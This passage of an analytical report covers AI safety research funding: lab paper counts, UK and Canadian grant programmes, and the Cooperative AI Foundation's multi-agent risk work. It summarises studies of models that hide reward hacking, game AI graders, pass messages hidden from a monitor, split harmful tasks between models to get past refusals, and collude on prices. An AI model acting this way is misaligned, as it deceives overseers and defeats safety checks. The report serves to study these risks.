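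The newest count of AI companies' safety papers is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades these companies on safety. Stein-Perlman kept the underlying list until July 2025, and the institute's staff extended it to the end of May 2026. The list covers research relevant to extreme risks and leaves out papers on hallucinations and on making models more capable.

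| Year | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 22 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 34 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| January to May 2026 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 |

The total rose each year through 2025, but all of the 2025 increase came from Anthropic, which published more than the other two labs combined. Of the other six companies in the index, Meta published nine papers over the whole period, Alibaba published four, and xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral published none. The institute did not report totals by subject, so the forecast has to be tested against individual publications.

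Research on model organisms did much better than Delaney and colleagues expected. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know about this goal then investigated the model, and three of them discovered the goal. Anthropic later released a similar open-source model for others to practise on.

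Delaney and colleagues had partly allowed for this, thinking Anthropic might continue the work against its commercial interests, but they made no such allowance for the other labs. In early 2025, outside researchers discovered that training a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in unrelated ways, such as giving malicious advice. OpenAI researchers followed up in June with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They reproduced the effect under several kinds of training, found patterns inside the model that drove it, and largely reversed it with a few hundred harmless examples.

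Google DeepMind also found a use for the method. In December 2025 its interpretability team gave up its goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks and adopted more practical ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, one reason the team gave was that researchers had become better at deliberately training safety-relevant behaviour into models.

The forecast was wrong mainly about usefulness. Delaney and colleagues reasoned that a simple, deliberately faulty model would teach a lab little about how to improve its products. That may be true, but to test whether its tools can detect a deceptive model, a lab needs one it knows is deceptive. As labs invested more in such tools, they needed more models to test them on. Research that looks commercially useless by itself can therefore become valuable because other research depends on it.

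In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post, a user called sanyer had already questioned whether fear of regulation would keep labs away from model organisms, saying that this depends on what the experiments find. If researchers struggled to make models misbehave, that would suggest alignment was easier than feared and weaken the case for regulation. A lab confident in its models might therefore welcome the research.

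The forecast for safety by design has held up better. One aim of that field is to prove mathematically that the risk from a system is below a set limit. The Future of Life Institute checked nine companies for plans that put numerical bounds on the risk of losing control of AI and found none. This is indirect evidence, because a lab could do the underlying research without having such a plan. But the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had committed £59 million to the field by 2024, so another researcher would add less than the labs' absence alone would suggest.

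The forecast about multi-agent safety was right for at least the first year. In April 2025 Google DeepMind's safety team published a long plan that divided the dangers of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people and systems. The team concentrated on misuse and misalignment. Google DeepMind did more on multi-agent safety later, which fits the expectation that the subject would matter more to labs as they released more agents.

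Control also had no papers in 2024, but Delaney and colleagues did not list it among the areas that would depend on outsiders. Sanyer asked them why. They had left it out because nothing in control seemed to conflict with the labs' interests, so they expected labs to take up the work if outsiders succeeded. That prediction was a good one. By 2026 OpenAI had a separate model reviewing the work of its internal coding agents and alerting staff to suspicious actions.

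Four cases are too few to show how reliably incentives predict neglect. They do suggest that incentives are a better guide for problems that harm people outside the company than for research tools, which a lab may suddenly need. A researcher who took up model organisms in 2024 because the labs seemed likely to neglect them would soon have found well-funded teams working on them too. The work could still have had a large effect, as the insecure code research did when OpenAI built on its result within months.

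## 2024 to 2026: British and Canadian grants for systemic AI safety

In May 2024, four months before Delaney and colleagues published their count of the labs' papers, the British government promised up to £8.5 million for research on one of these gaps, systemic AI safety. Canada made its first awards a year later. Both countries started with small, short grants to researchers outside the labs. Britain then put much more money into alignment, while Canada held a separate competition for social scientists and humanities scholars.

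### The British call

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, announced the grants at an international AI summit in Seoul. They would come from the AI Safety Institute (which became the AI Security Institute the following year), which had so far concentrated on testing models. According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk would lead the programme with Christopher Summerfield, a research director at the institute.

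In cybersecurity, for example, the AI Safety Institute already tested whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. A systemic project, it explained in *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, would instead examine how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to such attacks and look for ways to protect it, including with AI. The institute also wanted to know what could go wrong when AI agents interact in ordinary use, so its idea of systemic safety included much of multi-agent safety.

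In its guide for applicants, the AI Security Institute ruled out projects that only improved a model. It asked for work on risks that might arise within two to five years, and was less interested in AI abilities that could take much longer to develop. This timescale favoured subjects like medical chatbots over the extinction scenarios that worried Critch and Krueger. Its suggested topics included insurance against AI failures, identifiers for agents, and the risk that several transport systems relying on AI might fail at once.

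One aim was to find new people. In *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), its answers to applicants' questions, the AI Safety Institute said it hoped to support "groups we have little awareness of or so far underestimated", and it reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist at random. But every applicant needed an employer that could receive the money, which excluded people working alone. Every project also needed a British leader, though partners abroad could receive up to 30 per cent of a grant.

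The UK government opened a call for systemic AI safety grants in October 2024, with £8.5 million in total funding. It set aside £4 million for a first phase of about 20 projects, each worth up to £200,000 and lasting 12 months (*Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*). The rest would follow in later phases.

More than 300 groups applied. Outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20, so fewer than 7 per cent of applicants succeeded. Plenty of researchers were interested, but there was too little money to fund them.

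### What the first phase bought

The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 winning projects, covering finance, medicine, law, transport, telecoms and dangerous industries. Three were mainly about how AI agents interact. A team at Edinburgh studied agents in competitive and cooperative games, Yali Du at King's College London evaluated how well groups of agents cooperate, and researchers at Leeds looked at agents in telecom networks. These three projects could receive at most £600,000 in total. Another public agency, ARIA, later supported work on interacting agents through its Scaling Trust programme.

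Several other projects had little to do with how models work internally. Carl Macrae at Nottingham was to develop ways of investigating AI incidents and learning from them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 paper on AI governance, found that Britain still had no effective system for reporting such incidents. Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London studied what workplaces need in order to counter systemic risks. Mark McGill and colleagues at Glasgow and Edinburgh examined the dangers of AI in smart wearable devices, which can threaten the privacy of wearers and the people around them.

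Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang's project at Oxford dealt with decisions in which no option is clearly best, such as a choice between two very different careers. In *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, Hawes told the Oxford Robotics Institute that people already use AI for life-changing choices even though its makers didn't design it for that. The project was meant to produce software that detects hard choices and helps users think them through.

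The distinction between systems and models was less strict in the awards than in the call. Adel Bibi's Oxford team worked on testing and certifying agents that operate a computer, for example by sending email or making bank payments. Labs that sell such agents have good commercial reasons to do the same. A project at Imperial College London on confidential computing for AI could also improve a company's product. Both subjects matter to society, but the incentive argument for public money is weaker for them than for Macrae's incident investigations.

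The clearest published result came from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which used its grant to study AI-generated falsehoods during emergencies. In *Meta Oversight Board Submission Nov 2025*, Stockwell (2025) drew on the project to advise the board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, using the June 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran as a case study.

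The full report followed in February 2026. It found AI-driven information threats in at least 15 major crises around the world, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. The researchers thought the government's crisis plans could not cope with the speed and scale of such campaigns. They asked for a dedicated plan with clear rules on how officials should respond, Horton (2026) reported in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*. A count of crises doesn't measure how many people believed the falsehoods or acted on them. Still, this was the kind of work the call had asked for, since it dealt with the government's response and needed no change to any model.

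A second result, *CrediBench* (2025), is a very large dataset for predicting how credible a website is. It combines the text of web pages with a record of how sites link to one another and how those links change. Predictions improved when the researchers used all of this information rather than one part of it. They acknowledged the institute's grant along with two other British research awards, support from CIFAR (the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research) and another Canadian funder, and computers in Canada. So the dataset might well have existed without the systemic grant, perhaps in a smaller form or later.

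There are probably more papers from the programme, because researchers often name a funder only in their acknowledgements. Even so, £4 million spread over 20 subjects for a year could pay for only a few people on each.

### The second phase

The institute had planned the small grants as preparation for larger ones. Its two main tests of the first phase were whether the projects identified promising directions for bigger grants in the second phase and whether the researchers came to share an understanding of the field.

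By about June 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page listed the systemic call as closed and the 20 projects as under way, with no date for another round. The second phase seems never to have opened, and there seems to be no public account of what happened to the remaining £4.5 million. At £200,000 each, that money would have funded 22 of the 62 shortlisted projects that the institute turned down.

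The unspent balance may have gone into the institute's next programme, the £5 million Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and also covered the protection of critical systems. The sums are similar and the dates fit, but this is only a guess, because the government presented the Challenge Fund as a new scheme and did not connect it with the unspent money.

The lack of a second phase matters less for a dataset, which remains useful after its grant ends, than for a system for investigating AI incidents. Such a system needs someone to run it for years, and a one-year grant can pay for little more than the design.

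### From safety to security

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, shortly after the first grants were due to start. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, linked the new name to dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Kyle said its work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start.

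Critics did not accept that. UKAuthority reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works to make data and AI serve society, thought the government was turning from safety towards national security. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) goes further, arguing that the renaming removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope and gave affected people fewer ways to challenge its work.

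The systemic grants are poor evidence for either side, and the institute's later funding choices are more useful. The institute had planned to choose the winners by mid-January, a month before the change, and it went on to fund projects on workers' skills and personal privacy, which don't fit well with a narrow idea of security.

### The Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project

| Programme | Opened | Money | Largest grant | Projects |
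|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | October 2024 | £4 million, from a promised £8.5 million | £200,000 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | £200,000 | No public list |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million | £1 million | 60 |

The Challenge Fund was open to universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world. It covered misuse and human oversight of AI as well as critical systems. According to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the institute would favour work that could not go ahead without its support. This criterion is hard to apply because applicants have an incentive to say they need the money.

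The Challenge Fund received over a hundred applications in its first three months. The AI Security Institute also changed its payment terms, according to its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. It had planned to pay researchers when they finished, which small organisations could not easily afford, but agreed to pay them monthly instead. The fund closed in August 2025. The government had promised to name successful projects within 12 weeks of the launch, but no list seems to be public, so it is unclear how much of the £5 million went to systemic research.

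The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million and reached £27 million by February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is an average of about £450,000 for each of the 60 projects, more than twice the largest systemic grant. The total was 6.75 times the funding for the first phase of the systemic programme. It would have been about 3.2 times as much if the institute had spent the full £8.5 million on systemic grants.

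These ratios overstate the British government's preference for alignment, because the £27 million came from many funders. OpenAI alone gave £5.6 million, more than the whole first phase of the systemic grants. Other funders included Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud computing business, several charities, and the Canadian and Australian governments.

The companies' involvement fits the incentive argument. Alignment research can make their own products more reliable, and they were willing to pay outsiders to do some of it. The government named no AI company among its partners for the systemic programme. Perhaps nobody asked them, but a company would gain less from a study of union members or court procedure.

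Demand explains only part of the difference in budget. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, compared with just over 300 for the systemic grants, but its budget was nearly seven times as large. It had roughly £34,000 per application, compared with roughly £13,000 for the systemic grants.

Some of the alignment money went to neighbouring subjects. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris received a grant to study institutions and rules for AI systems in use, and how a system's memory affects its behaviour. Other recipients worked on the models themselves, including a Stanford team trying to make training results easier to predict.

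The institute's new priorities after February 2025 extended beyond the crimes and weapons that Kyle had listed. Most of the new grant money went to alignment, which was already a central concern of the labs, and the institute's new name alone does not explain that choice.

Even the larger programme had an uncertain future. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute promised a second round of alignment grants that summer. It later warned on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. British researchers in both fields therefore had trouble planning beyond a single award.

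### Canada's first projects

Canada chose CIFAR, a research organisation that already ran much of the country's AI strategy, to select projects. The federal government awarded it 27 million Canadian dollars to lead an independent research programme within the new Canadian AI Safety Institute. All Canadian sums below are in Canadian dollars.

CIFAR announced ten "Catalyst" projects in June 2025. Each received $100,000 for one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers. The descriptions in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) show that most were ordinary technical research. For example, Gauthier Gidel planned to automate the search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and Mijung Park wanted to stop image generators from reproducing private data.

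Only two of the ten were clearly sociotechnical. Matthew Taylor and Brian McQuinn were building CIPHER, which combines AI with human judgement to help civil society groups detect foreign interference. Jackie Chi Kit Cheung and Jin Guo planned to interview programmers and design better ways for them to control AI coding assistants.

Two more projects were mixed. Gillian Hadfield used ideas from economics and political science to study how groups of agents reason about social norms. Alán Aspuru-Guzik's plan to make automated chemistry laboratories safer borrowed from aviation and included a "black box" recorder. The remaining six projects aimed mainly to make models or agents more reliable.

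In November 2025 CIFAR added two research networks. One, on synthetic evidence in the legal system, is clearly about protecting an institution. The other, on linguistic inequality, could involve both how well models work in different languages and the effects on the people who speak them.

CIFAR put its 2025 spending at $2.4 million across 12 projects (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). The ten Catalyst grants account for $1 million, which would leave about $1.4 million for the two networks.

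### Grants for social scientists

CIFAR designed its next competition to attract people whom the first had mostly missed. *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, published in October 2025, required the main applicant to be an expert in the social sciences or humanities. Computer scientists could join only as partners. CIFAR offered up to $70,000 a year for up to two years. Potential effect on society counted for 35 per cent of the score, more than any other criterion.

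CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects and chose eight. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes all eight. The awards totaled more than $1 million, and eight grants at the maximum would cost $1.12 million, so most winners must have received close to the full two years of funding.

Six of the eight clearly concern people or institutions:

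- **Repeated use of chatbots.** Semra Sevi and Can Mekik planned to survey voters several times to find out whether a familiar chatbot persuades people more than a single conversation does.
- **Artificial empathy.** Michael Inzlicht would test when a chatbot's show of care makes patients trust it too much.
- **Correcting false beliefs.** Jean-François Godbout's team would test how well AI corrects misconceptions among English and French speakers.
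- **Indigenous governance.** Victoria Lemieux and partners would develop a way for Indigenous communities to oversee AI and their own data.
- **Certification.** Jesse Perla and colleagues would work out how to certify AI for particular professional roles, as societies already do for doctors and accountants.
- **Public consultations.** Seth Wynes and Sam Johnson would test whether a second AI system can catch biased information before it sways a group of citizens.

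The other two aimed partly at changing the models. Clemens Possnig's team wanted to use voting methods to let communities steer a model's behaviour, and Matt Ratto and Zhijing Jin planned to give language models a better grasp of social institutions.

Sevi and Mekik's project shows why outside funding can matter. Many AI labs could run such an experiment, and they have far more data on repeated use. But companies want regular customers, so a finding that those customers become easier to persuade would be awkward for them. Strauss and colleagues had found few company papers on behavioural risks of this kind.

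Canada also kept funding alignment research. In February 2026 CIFAR joined the British-led Alignment Project and supported four Canadian teams, each with $165,000 for one year and a possible second year. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes projects on retraining models that misbehave, estimating very rare failures, understanding how models learn, and guaranteeing safety when several agents work together. Each alignment team received more than twice as much per year as a social science team could receive.

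| Canadian awards | Projects | Approximate total | Clearly sociotechnical | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst grants, June 2025 | 10 | $1 million | 2 | 2 |
| Research networks, November 2025 | 2 | $1.4 million | 1 | 1 |
| Alignment grants, February 2026 | 4 | $1 million | 0 | 0 |
| Social science and humanities grants, March 2026 | 8 | Over $1 million | 6 | 2 |

If projects within each group received equal shares, the clearly sociotechnical ones got nearly two fifths of the roughly $4.4 million that CIFAR had committed by March 2026, or almost two thirds with the mixed projects included. Other readers might classify a few projects differently, but most of the sociotechnical work came from the networks and the special competition. Technical projects won most of the places in CIFAR's general call.

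It is too early to judge most of the Canadian research. CIFAR's highlighted achievements of 2025 included a study by Toronto's Vector Institute of how reliable 11 leading models were, work on safer companion chatbots at the Montreal AI institute Mila, and CIPHER, which was still in development. The social science projects had until the end of March 2026 to start, and their first written reports are due after a year.

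None of the ten original Catalyst projects reappeared in the awards of early 2026, so Canada had not yet shown that a successful one-year project could grow into a larger one. CIFAR still had money for this. By March 2026 it had announced awards worth about a sixth of its $27 million, although some of the rest must pay for running the programme. Its two-year grants also allowed studies that would have been hard to do on a British systemic grant, such as following the same voters through months of conversations with a chatbot.

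## 2025: the Cooperative AI Foundation's account of multi-agent risk and its grants

The British and Canadian programmes each funded a few projects on interacting agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation, launched in 2021, exists to fund such work. In February 2025 it published its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), which catalogues dangers that arise only when AI agents interact, or that become much harder to handle when they do.

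They called these risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied", explaining that groups of advanced agents were still rare and that researchers had not yet solved the simpler problem of making one agent safe. They also expected companies to leave part of the work undone. Companies will probably build protocols that let their agents communicate with other agents, because they can earn money from them, but they gain less from shared tools for monitoring agents and reporting incidents.

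At least seven of the 44 authors had a stake in this case, since they appear on the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of past grant recipients. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field. Lab employees also took part, with seven authors listing Google DeepMind as an affiliation, one listing Anthropic and one listing Meta.

### Three kinds of failure

Hammond and colleagues sorted failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. For example, driving on either side of the road is safe, but only if everyone picks the same side.

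To illustrate this, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American rules for making way for an ambulance, which told drivers to pull right, and another on Indian rules, which told them to pull left. The two copies blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. The design made failure likely because the training taught the models opposite habits, but each model followed its own rules correctly. The researchers expected such failures to become rarer as models get better at communicating, except where there is no time to do so.

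Conflict, in their broad sense, is any outcome in which agents with different goals could have made one of them better off without making any other worse off. It includes overfishing and lawsuits as well as war. In 2024 Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a fishing lake, graze a common pasture or manage industrial pollution. Each agent gains by taking more now, but the resource collapses if they all do. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs. Rivera and colleagues gave models control of eight imaginary countries, and all five models they tried escalated in some way. Researchers designed both games, so the results show that models can fail in these ways but not how often they would in a real negotiation.

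Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when sellers keep prices high together. Assad and colleagues found evidence of it among German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. They found that the software raised profit margins by 9 per cent in places with more than one seller and by 28 per cent in places with exactly two. They inferred the collusion from these margins, and the software was much simpler than a language model.

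### How two good agents can overcharge everyone

Suppose two shops each use an AI agent to set the price of the same product every day. One agent's daily profit depends on both prices:

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Agent prices high | 10 | 2 |
| Agent prices low | 14 | 6 |

If the agents meet only once, each earns more by setting a low price, whatever its rival does. It earns 14 instead of 10 if the rival's price is high, and 6 instead of 2 if the rival's price is low. Both agents therefore set low prices and earn 6 each, and customers benefit from the competition.

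The calculation changes when the agents meet every day. Let *w* be the weight an agent puts on the next day's profit, so that 10 tomorrow counts as 10*w* today. Suppose each agent prices high until the other undercuts it, and then prices low ever after. An agent that keeps its price high earns

10 + 10*w* + 10*w*² + … = 10 ÷ (1 − *w*)

An agent that undercuts earns 14 once and 6 on every later day:

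14 + 6*w* + 6*w*² + … = 14 + 6*w* ÷ (1 − *w*)

High prices hold if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) gives 10 ≥ 14 − 8*w*, so *w* must be at least 0.5. At 0.9, keeping the price high is worth 100 and undercutting is worth 68. The threat is also believable, because once both prices are low, an agent that raised its own would earn 2 instead of 6. For software that changes prices every few minutes, *w* will usually be far above 0.5, since a profit a few minutes away is worth almost as much as one now.

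Neither agent has to send the other a message. Each earns its owner more money, as the owner wanted, while customers pay more. A tester who examined one agent alone would see it respond to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price, which looks like healthy competition. The tester would find the harm only by running both agents together and measuring what customers pay.

The arithmetic shows that high prices can last, but not that real agents will reach them, because two agents that start with low prices have no reason to change them. Hammond and colleagues report that simple learning algorithms have reached high prices in simulations. They add that the law may not cover such cases, partly because it is hard to say that a basic trading program intends to collude.

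They concluded that alignment is not enough, which supports Critch's side of his 2020 argument with Christiano. But Christiano had agreed that institutions would need reform, and in this example the remedy might be a better competition regulator rather than a different kind of agent.

### Risk factors that researchers have tested on AI systems

Hammond and colleagues also described seven risk factors, or conditions that can lead to these failures. They could cite experiments on AI systems for four of the seven.

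The first is information asymmetry, in which one agent knows something that another does not. The seller of a good used car can't easily prove its quality, so a wary buyer may walk away and both lose. An agent may also profit by misleading others. Shearer and colleagues trained a simple learning agent to maximize its profit in a simulated market, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so mislead other traders about the market.

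Network effects arise from the way agents are connected, since a small fault can grow as it passes from one agent to the next. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as one for teenagers. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the original article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. The test measured lost information as well as new errors, since either could make an answer wrong.

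Attacks can spread in the same way. Gu and colleagues found that one doctored image could corrupt a network of up to a million simulated agents, and that the number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For instance, if every corrupted agent corrupts one more in each step, corrupting a million agents takes about 20 steps.

Selection pressures determine which agents survive. Developers and users keep the systems that do well and drop the rest, so a trait that helps an agent win can spread even if it makes everyone worse off. Vallinder and Hughes had groups of agents play a repeated cooperation game in which later generations could inherit successful strategies. Agents running on Claude cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. Those on GPT-4 started at around 70 per cent and declined, and those on Gemini often fell below 60 per cent. The results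 suggest that models of similar ability can differ greatly in how they treat others. They are weak evidence of which developer's agents cooperate best now, because the companies have since replaced these versions.

Multi-agent security concerns attacks that need several agents or that exploit the links between them. Jones and colleagues split harmful tasks between a capable model that refuses dangerous requests and a weaker one that does not. The capable model did the difficult parts, which looked innocent by themselves, and the weaker one did the easy but openly harmful parts. When asked for code with deliberate security flaws, each model alone succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, while the pair succeeded 43 per cent of the time. Testing either model alone for safety would therefore have missed most of the danger.

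An agent can also attack the system that supervises it. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on 120 invented documents which mentioned that certain phrases can fool AI graders, then asked it to write film reviews that would score well. Although nobody had suggested using the phrases, the model tried them in 4 per cent of cases when told that an AI would score the reviews, and in none when told that people would.

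### Risk factors that rest on history and theory

The evidence for the other three factors is more indirect. Destabilising dynamics occur when agents keep adjusting to one another and the adjustments reinforce each other. In 2011, two pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other until both had priced a biology textbook at $24 million. That was harmless, unlike the 2010 flash crash. Mathematical work on simple learning agents suggests that chaotic behaviour can become normal as the number of agents grows. Hammond and colleagues knew of no such case among the most advanced AI systems.

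Commitment and trust pose two problems, which the research agendas of 2020 had already noted. Deals fail without believable promises, but the power to make such promises also strengthens threats. The main example is Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union built during the Cold War to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were dead or out of action. Because nobody could easily call it off, it could deter an attack, but a false alarm might have been catastrophic. An AI agent with the power to bind its owner could create the same dilemma, though this is an analogy and not a finding about AI.

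Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or aims that none of its members has. A termite colony, for example, can build a mound that no single termite could. Hammond and colleagues imagined that separate tools for planning research, predicting how molecules behave and making chemicals could together design a dangerous compound that none could design alone. They called the subject speculative and gave it no case study. They knew of no advanced AI agents that had shown such collective agency.

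Nine of the 13 case studies in the foundation's account used language models, one used a simpler learning agent and three came from history. Most of those language models are now out of date. More capable models may coordinate better, but they could also make conflict and collusion worse, because those failures come from clashing goals. One case study gives some evidence of this. Motwani and colleagues asked one model to send another a message hidden from an AI that was monitoring them. GPT-2 never succeeded, while GPT-3.5 succeeded 18 per cent of the time and GPT-4 26 per cent.

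The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *New Report*, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Other researchers soon adopted the scheme. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) draws on the seven factors and argues that tests of single agents cannot predict such problems.

### What the foundation would and would not fund

The foundation's 2025 call for research proposals closed in January, a month before the risk report came out, but the two cover many of the same topics. Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, a notice to the university's own researchers, lists eight areas. The two high-priority areas were measuring the capabilities that matter for cooperation (what an agent can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). The others were incentives for AI agents to cooperate, AI that helps people cooperate, collusion,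 changing networks of agents, hidden information and transparency, and security.

This call was narrower than the one in 2024, when the foundation had kept its scope as wide as it could. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* explained that a precise list would help applicants judge whether their ideas fitted. Unlike the British systemic grants, the money was open to people anywhere in the world, including those without an employer. Grants had no fixed upper limit, and past ones had ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median near £150,000. A new track offered early-career researchers up to £100,000 for a year.

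The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* ruled out most work on aligning one AI agent with one person. Although this technically involves two agents, it is the ordinary alignment problem, which labs already have strong reasons to study. The foundation was also much less likely to support work on agents that share all their goals, because it believed that the most important failures occur when goals differ. For work on incentives, it did not expect to fund any project in which agents share rewards. The foundation's *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents* explained that this was because nobody will control how every agent is built, so a useful method has to work even when each agent pursues only its own goal.

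Under these rules, the foundation gave low priority to most research on miscoordination, one of the three failures in its report. This is consistent with the expectation that better models will solve much of it. The foundation also preferred work with very large effects on society to narrow applications such as coordinating self-driving cars. The ambulance experiment would have been a poor proposal for both reasons.

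The foundation also avoided funding commercially valuable research, because other funders would probably pay for it. This criterion applies the incentive argument to individual projects. It is easier to use than the Challenge Fund's test of need, since a reviewer can independently judge whether a result would have commercial value.

### Where the money went

| Recipient | Amount | Period | Subject |
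|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | $500,000 | 2024–2025 | How people judge whether one agent helped or hindered another |
| University of Michigan | $347,424 | 2024–2026 | Measuring cooperation among competing algorithms |
| University of Washington | $293,574 | 2024–2026 | How norms of cooperation emerge among selfish agents |
| Harvard University | $213,707 | 2024–2027 | AI support for negotiators in humanitarian crises |
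| Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | 2025–2026 | How training might give a model goals such as spite |
| Uppsala University | 639,830 kronor | 2025–2026 | Measuring AI systems' ability to coerce |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 373,000 kronor | 2025 | Risks to international peace from interacting agents |

The three grants that began in 2025 total roughly £150,000, about the size of one typical earlier grant. The Cooperative AI Foundation had made four more grants by July that it had not yet described, so this figure does not cover the whole year's spending. It also helped launch a $10 million joint funding call in 2026.

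GovSim, the fishing and grazing test, is among the benchmarks that the University of Washington grant supports. Agents scored poorly on it, but according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, they managed the shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. GovSim appeared in the year the grant began, so the foundation may have paid more for its later development than for its creation.

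One of the smallest grants may have been among the best value. In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation gave £10,000 to Akbir Khan at University College London to study opponent shaping, in which one agent acts to influence what another learns. Khan's project tested existing methods against new kinds of learner and extended them to more complex games. Related work produced a version of parts of Melting Pot, DeepMind's test of cooperation, that researchers with less computing power could run. Khan later joined Anthropic, so an AI lab gained some of the expertise that outside money had paid for.

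The Uppsala project, led by the peace researcher Sophia Hatz, received the first award in the early-career track. Hatz is trying to measure how well AI systems can coerce others and to model the risks at different levels of ability. Some of the abilities used to coerce also help agents cooperate, which is the main difficulty with the foundation's whole programme.

### When better cooperation backfires

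Backfire risk is the danger that work meant to reduce a harm will increase it. An agent that understands others well can find a deal that suits everyone, but it can also manipulate them. A believable promise can do harm too. Hammond and colleagues gave the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A criminal who could prove that the files would be unlocked after payment would collect more ransoms.

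The pricing example shows how hard it is to separate good uses of cooperation from bad ones. Each agent keeps its price high as long as the other does, and punishes any breach. Fishing agents could use the same skill to save a lake, and nobody outside the fishery would lose, whereas the shops' customers do. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion among language models in markets, lists how to distinguish harmful collusion from useful cooperation among the field's open problems.

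The Cooperative AI Foundation calls its policy of favouring cooperation over coercion "differential progress". It looks for abilities that raise welfare in many settings, and gives less weight to those that are just as useful for deceiving or overpowering others.

For its 2025 call, the Cooperative AI Foundation favoured measures that distinguish desirable uses of an ability from undesirable ones, according to its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities (High Priority)*. Applicants proposing work on opponent shaping, or on methods by which agents reward or punish one another, had to consider what could go wrong. The foundation would refuse any project whose contribution to such risks seemed to outweigh its benefits. It was especially interested in methods that lead to good outcomes for society if everyone adopts them and that still work if some do not.

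The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities (High Priority)* argued against agents that simply give way, because few people would use an agent that others could easily exploit. A useful agent has to cooperate with others who do the same and protect itself from those who don't. That rules out the simplest way of making agents harmless, because an agent that can protect itself must be able to refuse a bad deal and perhaps to retaliate.

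These checks are sensible, but they depend on reviewers' guesses about how people will use a result years later. Once a method is public, the foundation can't restrict it to well-meaning users. The checks also depend on whose welfare the reviewers count. If both shops adopt the high-price strategy, their combined daily profit rises from 12 to 20, so the strategy would pass a test that measured only the effects on the agents and their owners. The foundation's standard is the good of society, which includes the customers, but researchers can measure the customers' loss only if they include them in the simulation.

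The foundation treated differential progress as unproven. The topics it offered to fund in 2025 included how far anyone can develop the beneficial abilities without the harmful ones.

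## 2021 to 2026: summer schools and PhD fellowships in cooperative AI

Research grants suit people who already have a project and the skills to carry it out, but newcomers also need teaching, collaborators and an income. The Cooperative AI Foundation included scholarships and educational tools in its early plans, and by 2026 it was running or funding four programmes for people entering the field.

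| Programme | First held | Length | Latest intake | Cost or support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
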